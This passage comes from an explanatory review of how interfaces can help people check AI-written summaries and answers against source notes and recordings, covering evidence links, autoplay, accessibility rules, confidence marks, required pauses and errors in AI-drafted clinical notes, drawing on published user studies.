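| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |
| Average time, both kinds of summary together | 2.5 min | 1.4 min |

The percentages correspond to 5 and 28 correct answers out of 40 for the summaries with hallucinations, and 30 and 36 out of 40 for the verified ones. The difference for the verified summaries was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The time savings were significant for both kinds of summary.

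The low score without links is surprising because the notes were short. A typical note had about 300 words, which takes little more than a minute to read, yet people who had the notes but no links got seven out of eight questions wrong when the summary contained a hallucination. They were also about as confident in their answers as people with links.

The improvement from 12.5% to 70% probably overstates the everyday benefit. The researchers chose summaries with hallucinations and wrote questions that people could answer only by noticing that the summary and the note disagreed. In ordinary use, nobody points the reader to the doubtful phrase, and most summaries are sound. Experts who reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries of this kind found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three.

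Participants also read one of their own medical notes with the links, however they liked. Six started from the summary, and three of those went through every link. Five started from the note and used the links to clarify it. Two used links in both directions, largely to check whether the summary was accurate. Twenty people agreed they would use the interface for their own notes in future.

The links from the note back to the summary could help readers notice omissions. Hovering over a passage in the note highlighted the matching phrase in the summary, and holding down the Option key highlighted every passage that the summary covered. Any passage left unhighlighted was missing from the summary. A meeting assistant could mark the timeline in the same way, and a member who saw nothing marked around 36:40 might ask what happened there. But a short summary rightly leaves out most of a meeting,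 so an unmarked stretch may not be a mistake. The study did not test whether people noticed omissions, although two participants mentioned wanting to understand passages that the summary left out.

### Why video is different

These results don't carry over directly to video or audio. A reader can take in a highlighted passage and the sentences around it at a glance, but the words in a clip come one at a time. Someone can hover over ten phrases and look at ten passages in a few seconds, while ten 12-second clips take two minutes. Hovering is also an awkward way to listen, because the pointer has to stay in one place until the speaker finishes.

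The findings therefore apply best to transcript excerpts, which can repeat errors that only the recording reveals. An excerpt can also make a correct answer look unsupported when the evidence was on screen. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello selected a sample in which the video's text supported half of the claims. An AI model that could also examine the video judged 62.6% of the claims supported. Roughly a quarter of the claims that had seemed unsupported therefore gained support, though the model could have been wrong.

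For visual evidence, a still image is almost as quick to check as text. Kumar's system takes a fresh frame from the video at the cited time, and a model that isn't given the claim describes it. Another model then judges whether the description supports the claim. The reader sees the verdict, "grounded" or "unverified", beside the frame and can disagree with it. A still works well for a figure on a slide or the number of people at a table. It can't show what someone said, and if the claim is about a show of hands, the frame may come from just before the hands go up.

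The choice of image can also influence the reader. In *Scene-driven Retrieval in Edited Videos using Aesthetic and Semantic Deep Features* (2016), 12 students compared video scenes found by two search methods, and some comparisons used randomly chosen thumbnails. The researchers concluded that presentation may strongly affect how correct a result feels. The students had no real goal in searching, so someone checking a fact might be harder to sway. Still, a picture of the treasurer beside "$15,000" could make the figure more convincing without being evidence for it.

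### Going back through the transcript to the audio

People who can choose between text and sound use both. *Hierarchical Summarization for Longform Spoken Dialog* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that turned recorded interviews into short, medium and long summaries. Clicking a short summary opened the longer ones, the automatic transcript and the audio for the same passage. Yellow highlighting marked a key phrase in each text version so that readers could keep their place.

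Ten recent graduates rated 556 short summaries and found 71.4% of them free of errors in grammar or meaning. They found the meaning of 140 summaries unclear but managed to understand 92.9% of those by looking further. This is what they used:

| Source | Share of recoveries |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 40.8% |
| Audio | 20.8% |
| Long summary | 19.2% |
| Medium summary | 11.5% |
| Neighboring passages | 6.9% |

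The longer summaries were less useful than the transcript because they often repeated the short summary's mistakes or added little. A designer who wants people to catch errors should therefore link a summary to the transcript and recording, without a longer summary in between. People needed the audio often enough to justify including it, even though the interviews were clear and several were professionally edited. They would probably need it more often for a meeting where people talk over each other.

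The 92.9% measures recovery from confusion, not error detection. Li and colleagues asked participants to judge every summary, and counted a recovery when someone who was already confused reported understanding the passage. They acknowledge that they did not test subtle errors that nobody notices.

In their early trials, one such error reversed a speaker's meaning. The speaker, at an event about diversity, rejected the claim that there is no Black or Latin talent for certain roles and insisted, "The talent is out there." One of the models summarized this as a statement that there was no such talent. The summary was fluent, so a reader would have had no reason to look at the transcript.

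Participants also used the system freely on a recording of their choice. On average they spent 27% of the recording's running time, with a range of 7% to 76%. Most only wanted the gist. Six of the ten said they wouldn't use the tool for detailed or technical material, particularly if they had to learn it for work or school.

### Context and contrary evidence

A clip or excerpt that stops at the end of the supporting sentence can mislead. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) describes a prototype that turns meeting transcripts into notes and tasks. Its "show context" option shows up to three remarks before and after an item's source. At 23:10 this might show that the committee was still discussing the quote, but it would not reach the postponement 13 minutes later.

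To reveal a later reversal, an interface has to show other passages on the same subject, including any that contradict the answer. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an interface for AI answers about research papers. When a reader clicks a sentence, the interface splits it into separate claims and uses colored bars to show how many excerpts support or contradict each one. The reader can open an excerpt in its original document. The excerpts come from every source cited in the answer, because the researchers found that sources cited for other sentences often had relevant evidence.

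They compared the new interface with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers and linked to specific passages. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral or medical, spent 10 minutes reviewing one claim with each interface and then rewrote the claim from memory. A doctoral student from outside the team graded the rewritten claims without knowing which interface the students had used for each. The average grade was 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chatbot, and the new interface also did better on accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence.

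Both interfaces linked to exact passages, so the advantage must have come from something else, plausibly the sorting of evidence. One participant explained that with the chatbot, readers had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of sorting from that of the interface's other features, and one person did all the grading. In the roof example, sorting would mean marking one passage as supporting the approval and another, at 36:40, as contradicting it.

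The arrangement of evidence also matters. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people the same evidence links but placed the source documents either in a list or on a two-dimensional canvas. People judged summaries more accurately with the canvas and found the work less demanding. The biggest gains came in tasks about which documents were relevant. A recording's timeline already provides a layout. If a meeting assistant marked every passage about the roof on it, the member could see that the committee returned to the subject after the cited clip. None of these experiments tested such marking with recordings.

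### The case for and against automatic playback

No published study appears to have compared automatic playback with a plain link for checking AI answers, so the case for automatic playback rests on arithmetic and on experiments about entertainment.

Most people never click citations, and automatic playback would present the evidence to them anyway. This is a better argument for it than the 18 seconds saved in the earlier example. Suppose people click the link for one wrong statement in ten and notice the error in 80% of the clips they choose to play. They catch 8% of the errors. If every clip plays automatically and people listen much less carefully, they might notice only 20% of the errors, but that is still more than 8%.

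But automatic playback also makes people sit through clips for statements that are correct or trivial. Suppose 5% of statements are wrong, each clip takes 12 seconds, and a clip exposes the error in 20% of wrong statements. A clip is then worth playing only if a missed error would waste more than 20 minutes. Links let people check only the statements that matter.

People may also listen even less carefully than the example assumes, or switch the feature off. *Preventing users from going down rabbit holes* reports a study in which 394 people watched a series of videos. Some started each video themselves, some had automatic playback, and others had automatic playback with a switch to control it. People liked the version with the switch best, but it left them less attentive than those who started each video themselves.

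Automatic playback makes people watch more. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that 76 Netflix users in the United States watched significantly less when the researchers turned off automatic playback. But Netflix viewers aren't checking anything in the episodes. Watching more would help someone check an AI answer only if they paid enough attention to notice that the clip and the answer disagree.

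Automatic playback also takes away some of the viewer's control. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 YouTube users in the United States. Automatic playback and recommendations were the main features that made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. In separate design sessions, people preferred more control when they came to YouTube with a specific purpose, as someone checking a $15,000 figure would.

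The most serious objection to automatic playback is that the AI selects the evidence for its own answer and plays it before the member has decided what to look for. The clip at 23:10, for example, seems to confirm the false statement that the committee approved the quote. A plain link to 23:10 has the same flaw, but only people who click it hear the clip, while automatic playback would play it to everyone and leave some feeling that they had checked the answer. Showing the passage at 36:40 beside the player would reduce this risk, if the system can find it.

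### Sound, captions and controls

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, limit automatic sound. If a page plays audio automatically for more than three seconds, it must let users pause or stop the audio, or change its volume separately from the system volume, according to NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 1.4.2*. The rule exists because blind people often use screen readers, which read pages aloud, and other sound can drown out the speech. It belongs to Level A, the most basic of the standard's three levels, according to the DAISY Consortium's *Audio Control*.

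Audio counts as automatic if it is not the direct result of a user's action. The rule on automatic audio therefore covers a clip that starts when the answer appears, but not one that plays on click. A clip that plays on hover is harder to classify, because moving the pointer is an action but may not be a request for sound. Under NYU's guidance, audio is automatic whenever the user was not expecting it, so it is safer to apply the rule to hover playback too.

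Splitting the evidence into short clips is not a reliable way around the rule. The test in *Audio or video element that plays automatically*, from WCAG's publisher, W3C, does not cover several clips that together last more than three seconds, because the official guidance on them is ambiguous. Six automatic clips of two seconds each would fall under that ambiguity, and would probably be too short to check anything. The same page lists playing sounds only on request as a recognized technique.

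The clip can also play muted. The test in W3C's *Audio or video element avoids automatically playing audio* does not apply to muted media, and a silent clip won't disturb people in an open-plan office. But when the evidence is speech, a muted clip with automatic captions adds little to a transcript excerpt except the moving picture, and it has the same errors.

Incorrect captions can mislead people even with the sound on, because someone who has just read a wrong word may then hear it. Hearing users should be able to hide captions while checking a figure or a name. Deaf users depend on the captions, so a person who can hear should check important figures in the transcript against the audio.

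W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.13 Content on Hover or Focus* explains that when text appears on hover, people must be able to dismiss it without moving the pointer, move the pointer onto it, and keep it open long enough to read. These rules matter for people who magnify the screen, because a pop-up can cover what they are reading or appear outside their view. Western Washington University's *Content on hover/focus is dismissible, hoverable, and persistent* recommends content that is already visible or that opens with a button. An excerpt printed below the statement follows that advice and also works on a phone.

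The player should have keyboard-accessible buttons for pausing, jumping back ten seconds and changing the speed. It should mark the start and end of the supporting interval on the timeline, but let the recording continue past the end so that the listener can hear what came next.

For most answers, a sensible starting point is a visible excerpt with a button that plays the clip in place. A second button could play all the clips in turn for people who want to check the whole answer. With the earlier figures, that would take 3 + 6 × 12 = 75 seconds, only 3 seconds longer than automatic playback, and the sound would start only when the member asked for it.

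## Adding explanations, confidence marks or required pauses

To help people catch errors, a designer could add to the excerpt and its play button an explanation of why the answer is right, a mark showing the AI's confidence, or a step the member must complete before accepting the answer. In experiments, explanations have often led people to accept more wrong answers, and confidence marks have had small or mixed effects. Required steps have reduced over-reliance without reliably improving people's judgment. None of these experiments used recordings, but together they support a plain design that shows the excerpt and the clip, omits the AI's explanation, and requires extra steps for only a few statements.

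### A whole article, three passages or an explanation

The most useful comparison comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In it, 162 people each judged 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered where a study took place, the digital technology it used, the threat to the animal, the findings and the recommendations. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the CSIRO team had the same model write plausible false ones, which made up 30% of the answers on average. For a study in Scotland, for example, the false location was Alberta, Canada.

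Participants could open one kind of supporting information beside each answer. A third got the whole article as a PDF, a third got the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the rest got an explanation from a language model. The researchers told the explanation group that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model had written the answers. Its prompt asked it to justify them. For some of the false answers, the model explained why they were wrong instead, and the researchers left those explanations in.

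| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| False rejection rate (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

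People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only about 70% were right. Someone comparing only time and accuracy would miss this and choose the explanation, because it cut the time by 45% and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

The two derived rates follow from accuracy and acceptance. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accept and *d* the error detection rate. With 30% of answers wrong,

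accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *a* and leaves

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, the detection rate is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.405. The detection rates are approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers was an average and the researchers excluded some responses. If the true share was between 28% and 32%, the rates would change by at most about two percentage points.

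The paper charts detection of wrong answers, and its statistical tests are consistent with the derived rates. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, trailing the passages group by 1.78 standard deviations and the article group by 1.18. The paper reports no significant difference in detection between the passages and whole-article groups, so the passages group's apparent lead of 81% to 74% could be chance.

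### How similar accuracy hides missed errors

Out of 1,000 answers in this experiment, about 300 would be wrong. People with the whole article would accept 79 wrong answers and reject 64 right ones, for a total of 143 mistakes. People with the explanation would accept about 178 wrong answers and reject 14 right ones, for a total of 192. The totals are fairly close because most answers were right and people with the explanation rarely rejected those. But 21% of the answers accepted by people with the explanation would be wrong, compared with 11% for people with the article and 9% for people with passages.

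Overall accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. Suppose the same detection and false rejection rates applied to an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time. People would judge 90% of answers correctly with the whole article, 84% with passages and 95% with explanations. Explanations would look like the best design, although people using them would miss about three in five errors.

People shown passages caught the most errors but rejected about one in six right answers. They couldn't check further because the researchers withheld the rest of the article. A member who finds an excerpt inconclusive can play the recording from that point, so members should reject fewer right answers, though checking would take longer.

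The detection rates describe people who looked at the evidence, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had opened too little of it, such as fewer than four of the five explanations. In ordinary use many people open none of it, so users would find fewer errors with any of the three designs.

The result for explanations also depends on how the researchers produced them. They asked a small model to justify each answer. A stronger model told to look for mistakes might help people catch more of them. But some explanations in the experiment did point out the mistake, so people probably caught fewer than 41% of the errors that an explanation defended.

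People who saw explanations trusted the AI behind the answers more than the other groups did, although every group judged answers from the same set. They did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. Irons and colleagues connect this to research on stages of automation, in which people coped worse with failures when a machine recommended the decision as well as gathering the information.

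### Answers that combine several facts

The kind of supporting information affected accuracy most when an answer was a list or a summary. The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers about a location or a technology. For threats, findings and recommendations, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

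People given explanations accepted far more of these longer answers than the other groups did, and people given passages accepted fewer than those given the article. The researchers suggest that when checking was hard, people with explanations accepted the answer because it was easier, while people with passages rejected what they could not confirm. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

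This suggests that, for a meeting, an excerpt may be enough to check "the quote was $15,000", but three excerpts may not be enough to check a summary of the committee's reasons for waiting. Splitting the summary into single claims, each with its own excerpt, would make it more like the short answers.

The way a system searches for excerpts can also bias them toward its answer. In this experiment, the program searched using the words of the answer. A search based on "the committee approved the quote" would favor passages that contain "approve" or "quote", and could miss a remark at 36:40 about waiting for another roofer. A search based on the member's question would be less likely to favor the answer.

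### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations can also mislead people even when they aren't presented as a way to check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers from an imaginary AI called Theta to eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, and some with both.

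| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The error detection rate was 31.8% with sources alone and 23.1% with both.

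Even with sources, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. Each link led to a whole web page, so readers had to find the relevant part themselves. A link to the right ten seconds of a recording might help more.

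Even when people didn't open the sources, they caught slightly more errors than when Theta gave none (24.2% against 19.5%), so clicking doesn't account for the whole benefit of sources. The visible page names may have prompted some people to think harder, but the experiment can't show that. People were also more confident when Theta gave sources, even when it was wrong, much as unopened citations raised trust in the earlier experiments.

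Some explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, and each belonged to a particular question, so people may have agreed less often because those questions were easier.

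Showing the excerpts from 23:10 and 36:40 together would let the member notice a contradiction without an explanation from the AI. Irons and colleagues similarly suggest explanations that give a case for and against each answer. These may reduce over-reliance but probably won't eliminate it.

A button that asks the assistant to explain or reconsider its answer is a weaker remedy. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They kept their first answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

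### What people think a confidence mark means

A mark such as "85% confident" is quicker to read than an explanation, but people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Some interviewees thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so it did not need verifying. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

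These differences matter for recordings because transcripts can contain errors. If the treasurer said "fifty thousand" but the transcript has "fifteen thousand", an answer of $15,000 matches the transcript. A score for how closely the answer follows the transcript could be close to 100%, and a member who took it as the chance that the answer is right would be badly misled.

In the survey, 94.7% of respondents said they verified AI answers some of the time, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did. These self-reports are hard to compare with the low click rates in the earlier studies, because "some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty. Most respondents wanted to know when an AI was not confident, especially about health (79%). But asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to verify an answer. The most common was looking for other information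 online, and reviewing the AI's sources was also popular.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. The answer was right or wrong and came with no mark, with source icons, or with one of several signs of high or low confidence. The researchers assigned the confidence level regardless of whether the answer was right.

People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. They rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The mark therefore affected their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The researchers found no sign that its effect differed between right and wrong answers.

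The kinds of mark differed little in their effects, and several did no better than no mark. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the kind of mark no longer affected trust. But people lost more trust when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence mark. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of low confidence.

This experiment measured how a mark affected people's impressions, and participants could not open a source or act on the answer. Accurate marks should help more than marks assigned at random. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) found that people doing a meal-planning task about diabetes became more accurate when they could see the AI's confidence next to their own. However, only 18 people used that version, and each had answered the question twice before seeing it.

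### Marks on words, steps or the whole answer

A single score for a long answer does not show which part is doubtful, so marking the parts separately seems natural. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no marks, and a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into arguments for and against its main claim, with a score for each. A fourth saw the answer's words shaded in deeper red where the model had been less sure. Everyone could open links or search the web.

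| | No marks | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

People checked less when they had a diagram with a score marked on each argument. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions with the diagram and 55.7% with no marks. They also searched the web less often (24.7% against 34.2%). One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized all the key information. The diagram contained new arguments as well as scores, so the experiment can't show which of the two reduced checking.

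The drop in checking did not lower accuracy, and people with the diagram agreed with wrong answers about as often as people with no marks. The questions were hard enough that opening a link may not have helped much. One participant who verified carefully and felt very confident got only half of the answers right. Discouraging checks would do more harm in a meeting assistant, where users can often tell whether an answer is right by listening to ten seconds of audio.

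Shading individual words according to the probability the model gave them as it wrote raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about 6 percentage points each. People became more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise." The shading could also be misleading, because a model can assign a very high probability to the next word of a false statement, particularly when it is copying a mistake from a transcript.

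None of the marks significantly improved accuracy. One possible reason is that the AI's confidence scores were often too high, and the researchers deliberately left them that way to match current systems. More accurate scores might produce better results.

Until better marks have been shown to work, a short note about the evidence is probably safer than a score. With notes such as "no passage found", "two people speaking at once" and "discussed again at 36:40", the member can see what is wrong and where to look. A system can base these notes on the program checks and searches it already runs. It should avoid notes like "verified", which could lead people to skip the clip.

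### Making people think before they accept

People can ignore explanations and confidence marks. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses during diagnosis to avoid settling on an answer too soon.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In the three cognitive forcing versions, people had to do one of the following:

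- click a button to see the AI's suggestion
- make their own decision, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change it
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image

Other participants either worked without AI or saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The cognitive forcing versions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

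People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and found them harder to use. This is a serious problem for a product that people can stop using. If a residents' association makes its members wait 30 seconds for every answer, they may go back to asking a neighbor.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefits were larger on average for people who scored high on "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A step designed to make people think may therefore be less useful to those who are least inclined to check answers.

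People who commit to an answer first may still abandon it after seeing a wrong AI suggestion. In the diabetes experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra, participants answered each question alone before they saw the AI's suggestion. Their first answer was right in 203 cases where the AI was wrong, and they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of those (46%). In the same experiment, AI-written questions that prompted people to reflect did not significantly improve accuracy, but with 18 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

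### Less over-reliance without better judgment

An intervention can reduce over-reliance by making people ignore the AI more often, without improving their judgment of when to trust it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two effects. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, then answered again.

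One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red highlighting on words the model was less sure of. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what the AI was recommending.

For cases where the advice differed from a person's own answer, the researchers divided the share of helpful advice people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. If people follow 60% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful advice, the ratio is 1.5. If a warning lowers these figures to 45% and 30%, over-reliance falls by a quarter, but the ratio is still 1.5 because people have become more cautious without getting better at telling which advice to take.

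That is roughly what happened with highlighting and the missing answer on the logic questions. Both made people follow bad advice significantly less often. People also appeared to follow good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions, and none of the three improved it significantly on the jars task. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

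The ratio can be high even when someone ignores most of the good advice and so loses nearly all the benefit of the AI. Someone who follows 10% of the good advice and 5% of the bad has a ratio of 2, compared with 1.5 for someone who follows 60% and 40%. But if good and bad advice are equally common, the first person makes the right choice 52.5% of the time and the second does so 60% of the time. A designer should therefore look at both percentages as well as the ratio.

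The reminder's success is surprising, since Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings tend to have weak and mixed effects. It worked on two logic questions but not on the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect such a reminder to lose its effect as people get used to it, which is known as alarm fatigue. The reminder is very easy to add, but a designer should not count on it.

Everyone in this experiment, including the group with plain advice, had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Even with this cognitive forcing, people did much worse than if they had always chosen the better of their own answer and the AI's. On the logic questions, they were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice, but could have been right 62.1% of the time. On the jars, their average error was 45.7% alone and 47.0% with advice, but could have been 29.0%.

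People also did not reliably recognize when they had made a wrong decision about the advice. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision than after a right one. The version without a final answer also took people significantly longer, and that extra time would be hard to justify on every answer from a meeting assistant.

The logic questions and jars of beans gave people no evidence that could quickly settle whether the advice was right, so they could only use a pause to think harder. Someone checking a quote from a meeting can use the pause to listen to the recording. Pauses may therefore work better with recordings, provided that people use them to check the evidence.

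### Where to pause

Required pauses are most justified for statements that would do serious harm if wrong or that have weak evidence. Pausing on every statement wastes time on trivial or well-supported ones and teaches people to click through.

Suppose a set of minutes contains 100 statements, 5 of them wrong. Pausing on a statement takes 20 seconds and, if the statement is wrong, exposes the error 80% of the time. A system selects 20 statements for a pause, including 3 of the 5 wrong ones.

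| Where the system pauses | Time | Errors caught on average | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 statements | 33 min 20 s | 4 | 8 min 20 s |
| The 20 selected statements | 6 min 40 s | 2.4 | 2 min 47 s |
| The other 80 statements | 26 min 40 s | 1.6 | 16 min 40 s |

Pausing on only the 20 selected statements catches 60% as many errors as pausing on all 100, in a fifth of the time. Pausing on the other 80 as well is worthwhile only if a missed error among them would waste more than 16 minutes and 40 seconds. The advantage of selective pausing depends on choosing statements that are more likely to contain errors. A random 20 would contain one error on average, and at that rate each error caught would take 8 minutes and 20 seconds, the same as pausing on every statement.

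Selective pauses could also make people careless about statements without a pause. Suppose a member used to check half of all statements at random and now checks only those with a pause. With the same chance of noticing an error in each statement checked, this member would go from catching 2 errors on average to 2.4. For someone who used to check one statement in ten, the average would rise from 0.4 to 2.4. The pauses help people who rarely check the most, provided they take the pauses seriously. The results on need for cognition give some reason to doubt that they will.

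A designer can select high-stakes statements by type, such as sums of money, doses, names, deadlines and decisions. To find weakly supported statements, the designer needs other signals, such as muffled audio, overlapping speech, a low score from a model that compares the clip with the statement, or a later passage on the same subject. The AI's own confidence should not be the only signal.

Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that varied the subject matter to test whether people naturally take more care with high-stakes statements, so this is still unknown. They did find an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks. A pause could include such a description, for example "Speech recognition often confuses fifteen and fifty."

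A required pause should give people a task they can complete only by using the evidence. A countdown or a box marked "I have checked this" doesn't do this. For the roof quote, the interface could replace the figure with a blank, play the clip at 23:10 and ask the member to type the amount. It would show the assistant's $15,000 only afterwards, so that the member listens without "fifteen" in mind. A member who typed $50,000 would then see the mismatch. If the figures agreed, the step would take about as long as playing the clip.

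In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows food scientists evidence from a database of research findings before it shows the AI's answer. In an earlier study, five people had used an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence, and some seemed to anchor on the AI's answer. Six people with food science experience then used the new system. The researchers saw participants inspect evidence before revealing an answer, and trace discrepancies back to how the system had searched the database. Neither study measured whether showing evidence first helped people catch more errors.

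Asking users to fill in a blank works for a figure or a name, but a decision needs more context. For "the committee approved the quote", the interface could show the excerpts from 23:10 and 36:40 and ask which one gives the final position. This works only if the system has found the second passage. Lee and colleagues noticed the same limit with VArify, where participants could not check for information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. Requiring users to pause does not help them find missing information either.

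People also need a way to continue past the pause when the clip does not settle the question. If the member can choose only "accept" or "reject", they will guess when the audio is muffled. A third option, "can't tell", would let the statement stay in the minutes with a visible note that nobody has confirmed it. The association could then ask the treasurer.

For ordinary questions, members should be able to turn the pauses off, since they can switch to another tool. Some organizations can require pauses before anyone signs a document, as in police and clinical work. Even there, designers should keep pauses rare enough that people still listen at each one, and should track how often each pause leads to a correction. If people almost never correct one kind of statement, designers can insert deliberate errors to find out whether the statements are reliable or people have stopped listening.

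## Reviewing clinical notes and police reports drafted from recordings

Doctors and police officers now sign documents that AI drafts from recordings of their own conversations. They were present, unlike the member who missed the roof meeting, so they can check a draft against their memory as well as the recording. But if they miss a mistake, most of the harm falls on the patient or the defendant.

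### From a phrase in the note to the audio

An AI scribe is software that drafts the doctor's note for the medical record from the audio of a consultation. Abridge, which makes one, links the note to the recording through a feature called Linked Evidence. When the doctor selects any text in the note in a web editor, the editor highlights the matching passage in a transcript panel. The doctor can then double-click the passage or press a play button to hear the original audio. A separate tool searches the whole transcript for a keyword.

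Because the transcript appears first, a doctor in a hurry may skip the audio and miss a wrongly transcribed dose that only the recording would reveal. For doses and drug names, a safer design would play the audio as soon as the doctor highlights the text.

Letting the doctor choose the text avoids cluttering the note with links and makes it possible to check a single figure in a long sentence. But the doctor has to doubt the text before highlighting it. Abridge's instructions don't explain what the panel shows when the text has no source in the conversation. If the scribe has invented a diagnosis of diabetes, the message "no passage found" would be far more useful than the nearest remark about blood sugar.

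No published study appears to report how often clinicians open such links, how often they then play the audio, or how many errors they catch by doing so. Researchers have instead studied the edits doctors make and the errors in the drafts.

### Errors in 356 drafts

Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health, a university hospital system in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts for four types of error and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). The last column counts errors rated 4 or 5.

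| Type of error | Meaning | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft lacks something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The draft contains something that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | The draft misuses or misattributes something that people did discuss | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | The draft includes or leaves out something in a way that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

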